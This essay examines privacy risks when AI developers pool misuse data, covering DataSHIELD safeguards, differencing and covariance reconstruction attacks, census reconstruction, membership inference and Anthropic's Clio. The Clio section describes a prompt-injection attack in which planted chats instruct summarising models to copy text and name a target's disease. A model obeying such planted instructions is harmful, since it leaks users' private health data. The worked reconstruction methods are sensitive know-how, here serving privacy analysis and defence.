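The analyst would receive none of these numbers. In DataSHIELD's *ds.table*, one non-zero cell below the threshold blocks the whole table. B's server can still store the true table for later calculations, in which case the analyst gets a grid with the numbers 1 to 4 in place of the four counts. A and C would still return their tables, and the combined table would leave B out.

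The refusal itself gives the analyst information. The error message in DataSHIELD's *test smk ds.table* (2025), a file of software tests, states the reason (a non-zero cell below the threshold) and the threshold, and the analyst can list these messages by site. The analyst therefore knows that one of B's cells contains 1 or 2. Among 15,000 accounts, the small cell is almost certainly one of the two counts of flagged accounts. The rule has hidden the two account holders but revealed something about B, which a competitor might find more interesting. A threshold of 10 would widen the possible range to between 1 and 9.

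A different function for two-way tables, which DataSHIELD's *table2DDS* documents, blanks out the cells of a blocked table but leaves its totals visible.

Cells containing zero pass the check, and they can be more revealing than small counts. If the small laboratory has four accounts and all of them carry a pathogen flag, its row of the table shows 4 flagged and 0 not flagged. Both numbers pass, but together they reveal that every account holder there has been flagged.

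The table rule also doesn't prevent a regression from revealing the same count. A logistic regression of flags on tool access has two parameters, far below B's limit of 4,950, so it would be allowed, and B's first-round sums would reveal its count of 2 just as A's revealed its count of 40. Checking the outcome and the feature separately wouldn't catch this, because there are 14 flagged accounts and 3,000 accounts with tool access, and neither total is small.

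### Agreements, snapshots and logs

The DataSHIELD team does not expect thresholds to be enough on their own. In the 2022 statement, Avraam and colleagues list eight thresholds, which they designed to stop simple, single-step disclosure. These are among eleven protections that also include contracts, login rules and good maintenance. They say nobody should deploy the software in isolation.

Before the analyst logs in, a committee at the data holder reviews the proposed project, and the analyst signs an agreement that forbids any attempt to identify people. The data holder then gives the analyst access only to the variables in the approved proposal. In the EU Child Cohort Network, a DataSHIELD network described in *Early-life infections and life course health and disease* (2026), each cohort also decides whether to contribute to a given study.

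The analyst works on a snapshot, a fixed copy of the data, rather than the live database. A developer's flags change daily, so using a snapshot would prevent anyone from isolating the newest cases by running the same query on Monday and Tuesday and comparing the results. The DataSHIELD team also strongly recommends pseudonymising the snapshot. The data holder replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes, stores the key elsewhere and often coarsens other details, for example by keeping only the month and year of birth. Misuse records would need more protection, because people reveal who they are in the text they type. A developer would do better to leave out the text and include only fixed categories and scores.

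Each server also keeps a permanent log of every command, which only the data holder can read. If a single ordinary-looking command gives away a record, the data holder can't tell it from honest work in the log, so the developers have to fix the function. But an attack that needs several functions in a particular order does leave a pattern. In 2022 the team believed it could detect every such attack it had seen by analysing current and additional logs, though this would take significant work. In 2025, Avraam and colleagues wrote that the community was still developing automatic monitoring that could block an attack in progress.

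Without such monitoring, the logs mainly help to establish afterwards what happened and who did it. The 2022 statement mentions dismissal and loss of access to data as possible penalties. Svennblad and colleagues suggest that a data holder could also bar everyone else at the offender's institution. They know of no case of anyone maliciously attacking DataSHIELD with a multi-step method. This is mildly reassuring, but the users so far have mostly been vetted health researchers with careers to lose.

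Avraam and colleagues organise all these measures with the Five Safes, a widely used framework for deciding who may use sensitive data. It consists of five questions:

- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate?
- Safe people: can the users be trusted to use it appropriately?
- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- Safe data: is there a disclosure risk in the data itself?
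- Safe outputs: are the results non-disclosive?

DataSHIELD's features mostly concern settings and outputs. Avraam and colleagues list none for projects or data, and for people they note only that each study can decide whom to authorise. The data holders have to answer the questions about projects, data and people themselves.

### What "non-disclosive" means

Burton and Wilson (2026) describe the *dsBase* package as allowing "non-disclosive federated analysis on sensitive data". Avraam and colleagues use "non-disclosive" in a narrow sense, for summary statistics that are "not directly disclosive", which means that one result on its own does not expose an individual's data. The term does not mean that a set of such results is safe in combination. It also does not mean that an organisation's own figures are hidden from the analyst, since DataSHIELD can show each site's results by design.

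Avraam and colleagues claim only that the controls reduce the risk, and they warn that an authorised user with bad intentions may find a way around them that nobody foresaw. Svennblad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 statement, attribute the protection mainly to organisational safeguards and the controlled release of statistics, rather than to a formal worst-case guarantee such as differential privacy. Differential privacy mathematically limits what any result can reveal about one person.

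They also state that it depends on the servers enforcing the controls correctly and on the participants being "honest but curious", meaning that they may snoop but don't cheat or collude. The thrombectomy paper made the same "honest but curious" assumption about its server.

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* (2026) argues that federation changes where the risk is but does not remove the need for governance. Its list of possible controls includes a record of every query, code version, output and disclosure decision. A data holder could use such a record to work out why its server released a particular number, even after the software had changed.

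### An analyst from a rival company

No pilot among AI developers has been published, so the only way to judge how these safeguards would work between competitors is to reason from how they work now.

The technical controls should carry over almost unchanged. They run on the data holder's machines, and the parser applies the same rules to a rival company's commands as to an academic researcher's. But the thresholds set a minimum number of records, so they protect people in small groups. The figures a company most wants to hide, such as its total number of users or its bans for fraud, are large and would pass every check.

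Data-access agreements would need new terms. A ban on identifying individuals is enough for a hospital, but an analyst at A could obey it while working out C's share of the market. The agreement would also have to forbid commercial use of the results, and a breach of that would be hard to prove because logs wouldn't show whether a product team later heard about a number.

Reviewing projects is also harder between rivals, because the same query can serve both a good purpose and a bad one. A data-access committee can usually tell a medical study from an attempt to look up a neighbour. But a table of bans per million users by country would help investigators find where an operation is based and also show a competitor where C's customers are.

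Sanctions would probably lose the most force among AI developers. A university researcher who misuses data acts against the employer's interests and may be dismissed, whereas an analyst who obtains a rival's figures may be doing what the employer wants. Excluding the whole company would be a more serious threat, but the pool would lose that company's data, and if there were only six members, the other five might hesitate to do it. Financial penalties in a contract would avoid this problem, as long as the other members could show a breach.

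The command log could create a new risk. It belongs to the data holder, so C's staff could read A's queries and learn which kind of misuse A was worried about, perhaps before A had fixed the weakness behind it. Reviewing a draft before publication protects patients in a medical study, but it would come too late to protect C, because A's analyst would already have seen the numbers.

Many of these problems would shrink if the analyst worked for none of the companies. DataSHIELD already allows a trusted third party to run a central hub, with its own login, through which users reach the data. The companies could let only the hub's staff send queries and have them release only combined results. Dismissal would then be a real threat again, and no company's staff would see another company's figures before they were combined. The hub's staff would still see those figures, so the companies would have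 to trust them with the numbers they are least willing to share.

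## Reconstructing records from permitted statistics

DataSHIELD checks each result separately, so its thresholds do not stop an analyst from comparing two results that both pass. Subtracting one result from the other can reveal a single account. Statisticians call this a differencing attack.

### Two counts that differ by one account

Suppose an analyst at a rival company knows that a security researcher opened an account with Developer A from Portugal on 9 March, and wants to know whether A has flagged the account. The analyst runs one query that counts A's flagged and unflagged accounts, then a second that leaves out accounts opened from Portugal on that date.

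| Accounts counted | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A's accounts | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| All except those from Portugal on 9 March | 99 | 99,900 | 99,999 |

The total falls by one, so only one account fits the description. The number of flags also falls by one, so the researcher's account has a flag. The smallest count in the table is 99, so the attack would work just as well with a threshold of 10 or 50. A minimum cell size makes every count cover several accounts, but two large counts can still differ by one.

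Averages have the same weakness. If 400 accounts have a mean risk score of 46.8, their scores add up to 18,720. If the mean without one account is 46.6892, the other 399 scores add up to 18,629, so the excluded account has a score of 91. Rounding both means to one decimal place would make this inferred score uncertain by up to 40 points, so the attack depends on precise means.

To catch differencing, a server would have to compare each query with every earlier one, including other analysts' queries, because two analysts could send one each. Svennblad and colleagues advise projects worried about leaks to limit the number of authorised analysts. That makes it harder for analysts to work together, but a single analyst can still send both queries.

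### How a covariance becomes an equation

Differencing finds one value at a time. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, showed how an analyst could recover a whole column of records from means and covariances. A covariance measures how far two columns of numbers rise and fall together. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the hidden risk scores of *n* accounts, and let *v*₁ to *v*ₙ be a second column. Their covariance is

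Cov(*x*, *v*) = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*) / (*n* − 1),

where *x̄* and *v̄* are the means. Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*x*ₙ = (*n* − 1) Cov(*x*, *v*) + *n x̄ v̄*.

An analyst normally knows neither column, but suppose the analyst makes up the second one and sends it to the server. The analyst then knows every *v* and their mean, and the server supplies the covariance and the mean of *x*. The right-hand side is therefore a known number, and the left-hand side is a sum of the hidden scores with known multipliers. Each made-up column, or vector, gives one such linear equation. With as many equations as accounts, and no vector that is a weighted sum of the others, only one set of scores satisfies them all.

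Three accounts are enough to show this. Their hidden scores are 30, 45 and 90. The analyst sends the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), which both have a mean of 2. The server replies that the mean score is 55 and that the covariances are 30 and 7.5. From the formula, the first weighted sum is 2 × 30 + 3 × 55 × 2 = 390, and the second is 2 × 7.5 + 3 × 55 × 2 = 345. The mean gives a third equation because it reveals the total:

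*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 165

*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ = 390

*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ = 345

Subtracting the first equation from the other two leaves *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ = 225 and 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ = 180. The only solution is *x*₃ = 90 and *x*₂ = 45, which makes *x*₁ = 30.

DataSHIELD would refuse this particular request, because it computes a covariance only for more than six records. The method works in the same way for larger groups. (Huth and colleagues use one vector for every record as well as the mean, which is one equation more than necessary.)

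### The test on DataSHIELD

Huth and colleagues tried the attack on DataSHIELD 6.2, using the project tutorial's synthetic dataset of 9,379 records spread over three servers. They targeted the body mass index of 250 people on the first server. They created 250 vectors of random numbers on the analyst's computer, sent them to the server with a function for transferring matrices, and asked for each vector's covariance with body mass index. They recovered all 250 values, with a maximum error of 2 × 10⁻¹², close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

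None of the checks blocked the attack, because every covariance covered all 250 people. DataSHIELD requires each value in a two-valued column to occur at least three times. This rules out the most direct column, with a 1 for one person and a 0 for everybody else, but a column of random numbers passes. DataSHIELD's *Version 6.0.0* had also limited the number of variables in a covariance request, by default to 33% of the number of records. With 250 records, that allows 82 variables per request, and the attack needs only two.

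The time required grew in proportion to the number of records. Messages between the two computers took up nearly all of that time, and solving the equations took only 0.004 seconds for the largest sample.

The attack also worked on TensorFlow Federated, Google's framework for such experiments. Platforms such as NVIDIA FLARE let users write their own models in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, so an analyst can put the known vector *v* inside a model that predicts *x* from it. The model's slope is Cov(*x*, *v*) divided by the variance of *v*. The analyst knows that variance and can multiply the slope by it to recover the covariance. These platforms rely on people to review the models before they run on real data.

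Removing the covariance function would therefore not be enough, because the first round of a joint logistic regression could also provide the equations. When all the coefficients are zero, the server returns Σ(flag − ½)*v* for each feature *v*, where the flag is 1 or 0. If the analyst made up the values of *v*, this gives a linear equation in the hidden flags. DataSHIELD's default limit allows 82 parameters for 250 accounts, so the first rounds of four regressions could determine all 250 flags. Huth and colleagues warn that any sequence of queries that forms a solvable set of equations can leak records. Developers may find these sequences hard to recognise, because the equations can be spread over several functions.

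### Fresh noise averages away

A server could add a small random error to each mean and covariance, so a single run of the attack would give the true scores plus some noise. But if the errors are zero on average and the server draws new ones each time, the attacker can repeat the attack and average the results. Averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of runs, so if one run is off by about 20 points, the average of 100 runs is off by about 2. Huth and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 runs at four levels of noise, and the recovered values kept moving closer to the true ones.

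The server could instead give the same noisy answer whenever it receives the same query, but an attacker can get around this by drawing new vectors for each run, so that no covariance query is repeated. A more reliable defence has to limit how much an analyst can learn from all the answers together, as a privacy budget does. However, Huth and colleagues found that the budgets they tested also blocked ordinary analyses.

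### Too many answers that are too accurate

The covariance attack requires an analyst who can put made-up numbers on the server. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved a more general result that requires only counts. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a simple model. The attacker already knows enough about each of *n* people to tell them apart and wants to learn one yes-or-no fact about each, such as whether their account is flagged. The attacker may ask how many people with certain known characteristics have flagged accounts, but cannot ask about anyone by name. The server may change each answer by up to some maximum error.

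In the first version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible group of accounts. If no answer is off by more than α*n*, the attacker can work out the flags of all but 4α*n* accounts. With 100 accounts and answers that are off by up to 5, the attacker gets at least 80 flags right.

The attacker picks any list of flags that is consistent with all the answers, and this list can be wrong about at most 20 of the 100 accounts. If it were wrong about more than 20, it would either miss more than 10 real flags or include more than 10 false ones. The queries covered every group of accounts, so the attacker has already asked about the group containing those 10 or more errors of the same kind. For that group, the true count and the count from the attacker's list would differ by more than 10. But both counts must be within 5 of the server's answer, so they can differ by at most 10. The attacker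 doesn't need to know which query rules out a bad list, because the chosen list has to fit all the answers.

Querying every possible group drawn from 100 accounts would take about 10³⁰ queries. The second version uses random queries, whose number grows only in proportion to the number of accounts, *n*, and finds the flags with a standard optimisation method. However, it needs more accurate answers. The number of wrong flags grows roughly with the square of the error in the answers, so the attack recovers most of the flags only if the error is well below the square root of *n*. For 400 accounts the square root is 20, so changing each count by one or two would give little protection.

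Neither version depends on averaging, so it doesn't matter whether the server draws new noise each time or repeats it. The queries can also look ordinary. Later researchers showed that counts of people with particular combinations of ordinary characteristics can be enough. Some other queries, such as histograms or counts of accounts above a given score, are safer.

Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary of the principle: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy". They also warn that preventing reconstruction does not by itself preserve privacy. For example, a server could compute every answer from a random half of the accounts. The attacker could not recover the flags of the accounts left out, but might learn everything about those in the sample.

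### The 2010 US census

The largest demonstration, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), used 34 sets of tables on age, sex, race and ethnicity, out of the 180 that the Census Bureau had published for anyone to download. Most of the tables covered single census blocks, the smallest geographic unit, some of which have only one resident.

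One such block is in Yankton, South Dakota. The race table shows that its only resident is white. A table of white residents by sex and age shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third table shows that he isn't Hispanic. Together, these tables give a complete record that none contains alone. For larger blocks, the researchers wrote each published count as an equation and used software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

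They could also calculate how much any two solutions for a block might differ. When ages were sorted into 38 groups, only one solution was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records in their solution could differ from the true ones, but in the least certain 5% of blocks, where 53 million people lived, up to 42% could differ.

These records came from a file in which the Bureau had already swapped some households between places to protect them. Abowd and colleagues therefore also tested whether the reconstructed records could be linked to named people and reveal their real answers. In the blocks they had solved exactly, they looked at 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block. An attacker could infer these people's real answers with 95% accuracy.

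In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) disputes an earlier claim that Bureau researchers could re-identify 179 million people. Muralidhar argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and attach different identities to the records, so a single reconstruction proves little. This objection is reasonable where several reconstructions fit, but it fails for the 97 million people whose blocks have only one.

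The attack does much better than guessing, at least for the 3.4 million people in the second test, although others, including Ruggles and Van Riper, have argued that it is no better. A good guess for most people would be the most common race and ethnicity on their block, but by definition this guess is wrong for everyone in that test.

*It's None of Their Damn Business* (2023), a history of privacy in the census, makes the more practical objection that the protections used from 1970 to 2010 worked extremely well, because there is no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. It also argues that the demand for change came from the Bureau's staff rather than the public. For 2020, the Bureau switched to methods based on differential privacy, which add random error to every population count below the state level.

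The lack of known cases is evidence that few people have tried, though a successful attacker might not announce it. People may gain little from reconstructing a neighbour's race and age group, which they can often learn more easily in other ways. A list of accounts flagged for writing malware would be worth more effort, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring for misuse data than for the census.

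### The dispute over trusting the analyst

The researchers at Helmholtz Munich and the University of Bonn who discovered the covariance attack had been using DataSHIELD in a health project. They told its developers three weeks before they published. Morgan, who chaired DataSHIELD's advisory board, and Hasenauer, one of the researchers behind the attack, announced the problem jointly in October 2022 in *Vulnerability in federated analysis software*. They stressed that only a logged-in analyst with malicious intent could carry out the attack, and that the server's logs would record it.

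A few days later, Avraam and colleagues wrote that the discovery "does not materially change data protection" in studies with strong rules on data access. They relied on contracts, sanctions and the logs to deal with multi-step attacks.

Huth and colleagues accept that an attacker would normally need login details, but they do not think security should depend only on the analyst being trustworthy. If it did, federation would be unnecessary, because the data holders could put their records in one place for the trusted analyst. They also ask who would be liable under data-protection law if someone used an unforeseen attack.

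Their argument goes a little too far. Even with an honest analyst, federation keeps a stolen laptop from exposing everyone's records and lets each data holder withdraw access at any time. But it doesn't stop an analyst from rebuilding a record. In the version of DataSHIELD that Huth and colleagues tested, the main deterrent was the risk of being caught afterwards, which is weaker when the analyst works for a rival company.

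The two sides have since moved closer together. Huth and Hasenauer co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Avraam and colleagues claim only to reduce the risk of disclosure.

### What DataSHIELD blocks now

Huth and colleagues proposed making it harder for an analyst to place known vectors on the server. They worked with DataSHIELD's developers to decide which functions to block by default. They expected version 6.4 to introduce this change, but Avraam and colleagues already list it among the defaults of version 6.3.

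All eight blocked functions can help an analyst create known numbers on the server. One of them received the matrices in the test. The random-number generators can help because another of the eight sets the seed, the starting value that determines which numbers come out. An analyst who chooses the seed can produce the same numbers on another computer. The two functions that the "carrot" level adds could presumably help an attacker assemble a known vector piece by piece.

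Differencing relies on the functions for selecting and joining records, which the default level still allows, and needs none of these eight. DataSHIELD's community has also written more than 20 add-on packages, and a new function in any of them could restore a way to create known vectors. In 2025 the project was still setting up a formal process for auditing packages.

The project was also still developing automatic monitoring, which could look for requests for hundreds of covariances between one variable and columns the analyst had created. Differencing would be much harder to spot, because honest analysts also drop a record and repeat a query, for instance to see whether one extreme value explains a result.

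### Millions of accounts or a few hundred

An AI developer's full table of accounts would be an awkward target for the covariance attack. With 10 million accounts, the attacker would need 10 million vectors with 10 million numbers each. At eight bytes per number, that is 800 terabytes to send to the server. If each covariance took one second, the queries would take 116 days, and longer vectors would probably slow them down further. Solving the equations would eventually become the main obstacle, because the work grows with the cube of the number of accounts. Going from 400 accounts to 10 million multiplies it by about 16 trillion. (Huth and colleagues mention approximate methods that would reduce this.)

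But an attacker would care most about the flagged accounts, which are far fewer. If a filter leaves 400 of them, the attacker needs 400 vectors totaling 160,000 numbers, or a little over one megabyte. At one second per covariance, recovering all the risk scores would take less than seven minutes. The attacker could then reuse the same vectors to recover other columns, such as the date each account was opened or the number of messages it sent.

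The attacker might not need a filter, because a vector can have random numbers for 400 chosen accounts and zeros for all the others. Each vector of this kind gives an equation containing only those 400 scores, so 400 vectors are enough to recover the scores from a table of any size. The attacker would need to know which rows to choose, but sorting the table by risk score, for example, would put the most serious cases together.

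This attack would not reveal what users typed if the developer left the text out of the table, and the recovered rows would have no names. *Anonymization* (2024), a review of research on anonymous data, points out that reconstruction is strictly speaking different from re-identification, but gives an attacker records to match against other sources. If only one account was opened from Portugal on 9 March, anyone who knows when the researcher signed up can find the researcher's row.

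### Queries fixed in advance

All of these attacks become harder if the analyst cannot choose the queries. *Anonymization* distinguishes systems that answer an analyst's questions from releases in which the data holder decides beforehand what to compute. An analyst who can choose the questions can design unusual ones to exploit a weakness. An attacker with a fixed release must work from the published numbers, and often needs many of them or extra knowledge about the people in the data.

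AI developers could agree on a few tables and regressions and run only those. Nobody could then send a random vector or leave out the accounts from one country on one day. The pool would also release far fewer numbers. If it published 20 counts per quarter about 400 flagged accounts, it would release 80 numbers in a year, or one for every five accounts, which is too few to determine 400 risk scores. By comparison, the census tables in the reconstruction contained about 5 billion independent counts for 309 million people, or 16 per person.

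The census tables were also fixed in advance, so fixing the queries isn't enough if they are too numerous or too detailed. Abowd and colleagues found that using 32 sets of tables instead of 34 lowered the share of blocks with only one solution from 70% to 65%. Even a short list of tables can expose someone through a very small cell or a revealing zero.

Repeated releases can also make differencing possible again. If the pool publishes a running total every month and one cell rises from 14 to 15, readers learn about a single new account. Separate monthly figures would avoid this if each month's figures had to pass the threshold. Corrections are harder to handle, because if a developer overturns a ban and reissues an old table, comparing the two versions reveals that account's old category. The developers could publish such changes in batches.

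With fixed queries, the developers can check for these problems before releasing anything. They could subtract every pair of planned tables to look for small differences. They could also repeat Abowd and colleagues' calculation of how far two datasets that fit all the tables could differ. If the answer were close to zero, they would know to publish less. But analysts could not follow up a surprising result immediately. When a new kind of misuse appeared, the developers would have to check any new query about it against everything they had already released.

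## Identifying people from text summaries, topic counts and shared models

Developers can set their queries in advance only for categories of misuse that someone has already thought of. New kinds of misuse turn up first in the text of conversations, so developers may also want to share lists of topics, written summaries of what users are doing, or models trained on the logs. These outputs can expose people even when no table has a small cell.

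### Chat logs and clinical tables

A clinical table has fixed columns, and thousands of patients share a blood pressure of 130, but a chat log contains whatever the user typed, such as a CV, a password or a complaint about a named colleague. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 10% of 5,000 sampled conversations with Anthropic's Claude contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation.

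Software can find email addresses and phone numbers because they have a predictable format, but descriptions that identify someone are harder to detect. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a developer from a named city who posted about a start-up on a certain date. Those details could be enough to find the person, but a pattern-matching filter would catch none of them.

The content that matters most in a misuse pool is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations. Anyone who knows the sample size can turn the percentage back into a count, so such a small percentage may be less anonymous than it looks.

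A patient usually has one row in a clinical table, but a chatbot user may have thousands of conversations and an offender may have dozens of accounts. One person could therefore meet a minimum of 25 conversations in an evening, and one scam network could meet a minimum of 25 accounts. Heavy users are also easier to identify, because few people share the same long list of interests.

Hospitals code diagnoses from an existing list, but analysts looking for new misuse often have to create categories after seeing the data. If most of the conversations in a category come from one small group, the category's title may describe what that group did, and publishing the title then reveals it regardless of the count reported with it.

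### Many harmless frequencies

Geneticists used to publish how common each of many thousands of genetic variants was among the patients in a study. *Resolving individuals contributing trace amounts of DNA to highly complex mixtures* (Homer and colleagues, 2008) showed that these frequencies can together reveal whether a particular person is in the group, even though a single frequency reveals nothing about any patient. The method compares the person's DNA with the group's frequencies and with those of a similar reference population. Each member's DNA shifts the group's frequencies very slightly towards their own variants, and the shift becomes detectable when it is added up over enough variants. The method could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. The US National Institutes of Health responded by withdrawing such frequencies from public access.

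Membership inference means working out from released results whether someone is in the data. It matters little if the data covers everyone who uses a chatbot, but a great deal if it covers only accounts banned for malware.

Suppose a developer publishes the share of its banned accounts that have asked about each of several thousand topics. For each topic *j*, let *q*ⱼ be that share, and let *p*ⱼ be the share among similar accounts without a ban. Let *x*ⱼ be 1 if the target has asked about the topic and 0 otherwise. A simplified version of the genetic test adds up

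Σ (*x*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)(*q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)

over all the topics. If the target is not among the banned accounts, the two brackets are unrelated, and the positive and negative terms tend to cancel. If the target is one of *n* banned accounts, it has moved every *q*ⱼ a little towards *x*ⱼ, so the terms lean positive. This lean grows in proportion to the number of topics, *K*, while the random variation grows only with the square root of *K*. For independent topics that are about equally common, a member's total is higher than a non-member's by an average of √(*K*/*n*) standard deviations.

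With 400 banned accounts and 20 topics, the gap is 0.22 standard deviations, which is too small to use. With 10,000 topics, it is 5 standard deviations. If an attacker tested 100,000 accounts, including the 400, and picked every account whose total was more than 3 standard deviations above zero, they would find about 391 of the banned accounts and wrongly pick about 134 others. Raising the minimum cell size would help only by removing topics from the list.

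The attack has demanding conditions. For 10,000 topics to have at least three accounts each, the average banned account must have touched 75 topics, so the attack works best on heavy users. Real topics also overlap, so 10,000 of them give the attacker less information than 10,000 independent ones would. The comparison group has to resemble the banned accounts in everything but the ban, or the test will pick out anyone with an interest in security. The attacker must also already know what the target asks about. An employer that monitors its staff's computers might know this, and so might a competitor in the pool if the target uses its chatbot for the same purposes.

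### From conversations to descriptions

Anthropic built Clio to describe what large numbers of people do with Claude without having staff read the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then groups the answers into clusters.
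3. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. Another model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

Tamkin and colleagues used the scoring model to measure private content at each stage. The share containing private content fell from about 10% of the raw conversations to 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final descriptions scored 3 or below. These results depend on the accuracy of the scoring model, which was right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions. The researchers had made the unsafe test descriptions by inserting fictional private details into safe ones, so the test mainly measures whether the model detects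 such details.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of ordinary conversations in the right broad category, but only 84% of those on harmful topics. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful examples. The 84% figure is still the more relevant one for a misuse pool, and at that rate about one conversation in six would go into the wrong category.

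Clio is most useful for finding misuse that can't be seen in any one conversation. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led Anthropic to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam. Another cluster came from accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and unusual traffic from a few accounts exposed people reselling access to Claude. A fixed table would probably have had no column for any of these. But Clio doesn't help with a single extreme case, because it detects patterns across many conversations.

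Anthropic found these networks with what it calls a different version of Clio, used for safety work. This version switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. The reported leakage figures therefore apply to the research version, and a pool that wanted to share the safety version's findings would have to test that version separately.

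Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Urania* that nobody can state an exact guarantee even for the research version, because the protection depends on how well a language model follows its instructions.

### Secrets planted in conversations

Researchers can measure leakage by planting a known secret in a conversation and looking for it in the output. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 60% of them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, secrets appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained secrets. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and removing strings that looked like identifiers reduced this to zero, but also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

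The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the filter's patterns included the format of the planted secrets, which the designers of a real filter would not know in advance. Mehta also applied the filter and the minimum cluster size together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. A minimum size can't stop a summary from quoting somebody in a large cluster, so the filter probably provided most of the protection there. The clearest lesson is that a summary should never quote users. Mehta did not test Clio, whose summaries are not meant to quote them.

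Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested it in *CLIOPATRA*, using a copy they ran themselves. They took 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset, and added a synthetic chat that mentions a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knows the age, the gender and one symptom, and tries to identify the disease from a list of possible ones.

The copy of Clio publishes only clusters of at least 50 chats. The attacker plants 49 chats about a person with the target's age, gender and symptom. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it; otherwise, Clio discards the cluster. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the first model to copy the text unchanged and for the summarising model to name the disease. The minimum size is meant to protect people in small groups, but here it helps the attacker, because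 a published cluster suggests that a fiftieth chat matched.

When the copy used Claude models, the attack extracted a disease for 17% of the targets, and all of them were correct. With Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, it extracted a disease for 65% of the targets, and 98% of those were correct. Clio's instructions were written for Claude, which may explain some of the difference. In a separate test on coding chats, the attack recovered 56 of 100 secret access keys, but each user had asked for the key to appear exactly as typed.

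Annamalai and colleagues ran the privacy check on 163 descriptions from which they had correctly extracted the disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender are common information. That reasoning is sound if the reader is a stranger, but a friend who knows the patient's age and symptoms can recognise the description and learn the disease from it. Clio's low leakage figures are compatible with the success of this attack because the two results apply to readers who know different things.

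Larger datasets make the attack much harder. In tests with Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers the attack produced in the largest test were still all correct.

### The dispute over planted chats

The question became more practical in August 2026, when Anthropic published the results of a pilot with three outside research groups. The groups studied Claude usage through Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. Each group received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic released these results publicly. It removed or edited less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly those describing how users had got around its safeguards.

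Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the specialists identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the project's wording had carried over into the cluster's description. The appendix also says that readers can sometimes recover a suppressed number. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must be high frustration.

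The specialists worked only from the published results, so they did not test planted chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, and the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling, form a cluster and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send huge numbers of conversations.

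Random sampling is Anthropic's best defence because planting more chats does not make the target's chat more likely to be chosen. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who plants 50,000 gets about 50 into the sample, but the target's chat still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being chosen.

A misuse pool would lose most of this protection. Misuse is so rare that developers would want to include every case, so the target would always be in the data. Attackers could get their own chats included by deliberately breaking the rules, and some offenders in the data already run accounts in bulk.

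One remedy is to have the model choose labels from fixed lists instead of writing summaries. Annamalai and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that labels chats this way and publishes only results covering at least 100 users. A hidden instruction cannot add somebody's disease to a fixed label. An attacker could still plant accounts to help a rare group reach 100 users, but would then have to infer the disease from counts.

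### What an update contains

Developers might also train a shared model, for example to detect a new kind of scam. As in a joint regression, each developer sends the coordinator an update, which is the change that would make the model fit that developer's records better.

An update can contain an individual record. Suppose a developer's score vector in a joint logistic regression comes from a single flagged account, which the model had given a 2% chance of being flagged. The vector's intercept entry is then 0.98, and its risk-score entry is 0.98 times the account's risk score. If the second entry is 89.18, dividing it by 0.98 gives the risk score, 91. If the update covers thousands of accounts, the same division gives only a mixture of their risk scores.

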